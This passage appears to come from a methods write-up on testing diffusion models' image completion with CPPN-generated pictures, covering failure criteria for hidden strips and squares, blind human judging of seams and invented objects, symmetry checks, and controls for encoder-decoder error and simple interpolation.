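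A completion of a narrow strip should count as a failure if it is further from the original than 95% of these alternatives, provided that the model fills the same strip in photographs accurately. That rule makes little sense for a large square, because a new arrangement of blobs there is as reasonable as the original. For a large square, a failure would be a visible seam or a recognisable object, such as a face, that nothing in the visible part suggests.

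The people judging seams and objects should see the completions mixed with the originals, without knowing which are which. They will see objects in some of the originals too, so the evidence against the model is the difference between the two rates. If they report an object in 5% of the originals and 40% of the completions, that difference is 35 percentage points.

Pictures with mirror symmetry allow a stricter comparison. If the tester hides a square on the right and leaves its counterpart on the left visible, the model could fill the gap with a mirror image of the counterpart. A model that draws different blobs there has missed the symmetry, but it hasn't turned the picture into something familiar, so the tester should record these two errors separately.

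Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels. Before the test, the tester should pass undamaged CPPN pictures through the encoder and decoder alone, because any error they introduce would otherwise look like a failure to complete the picture. The tester also compares the model with simple interpolation. If interpolation fills the narrow strips as accurately as the model does, the model's good score may only mean that the pictures were smooth.
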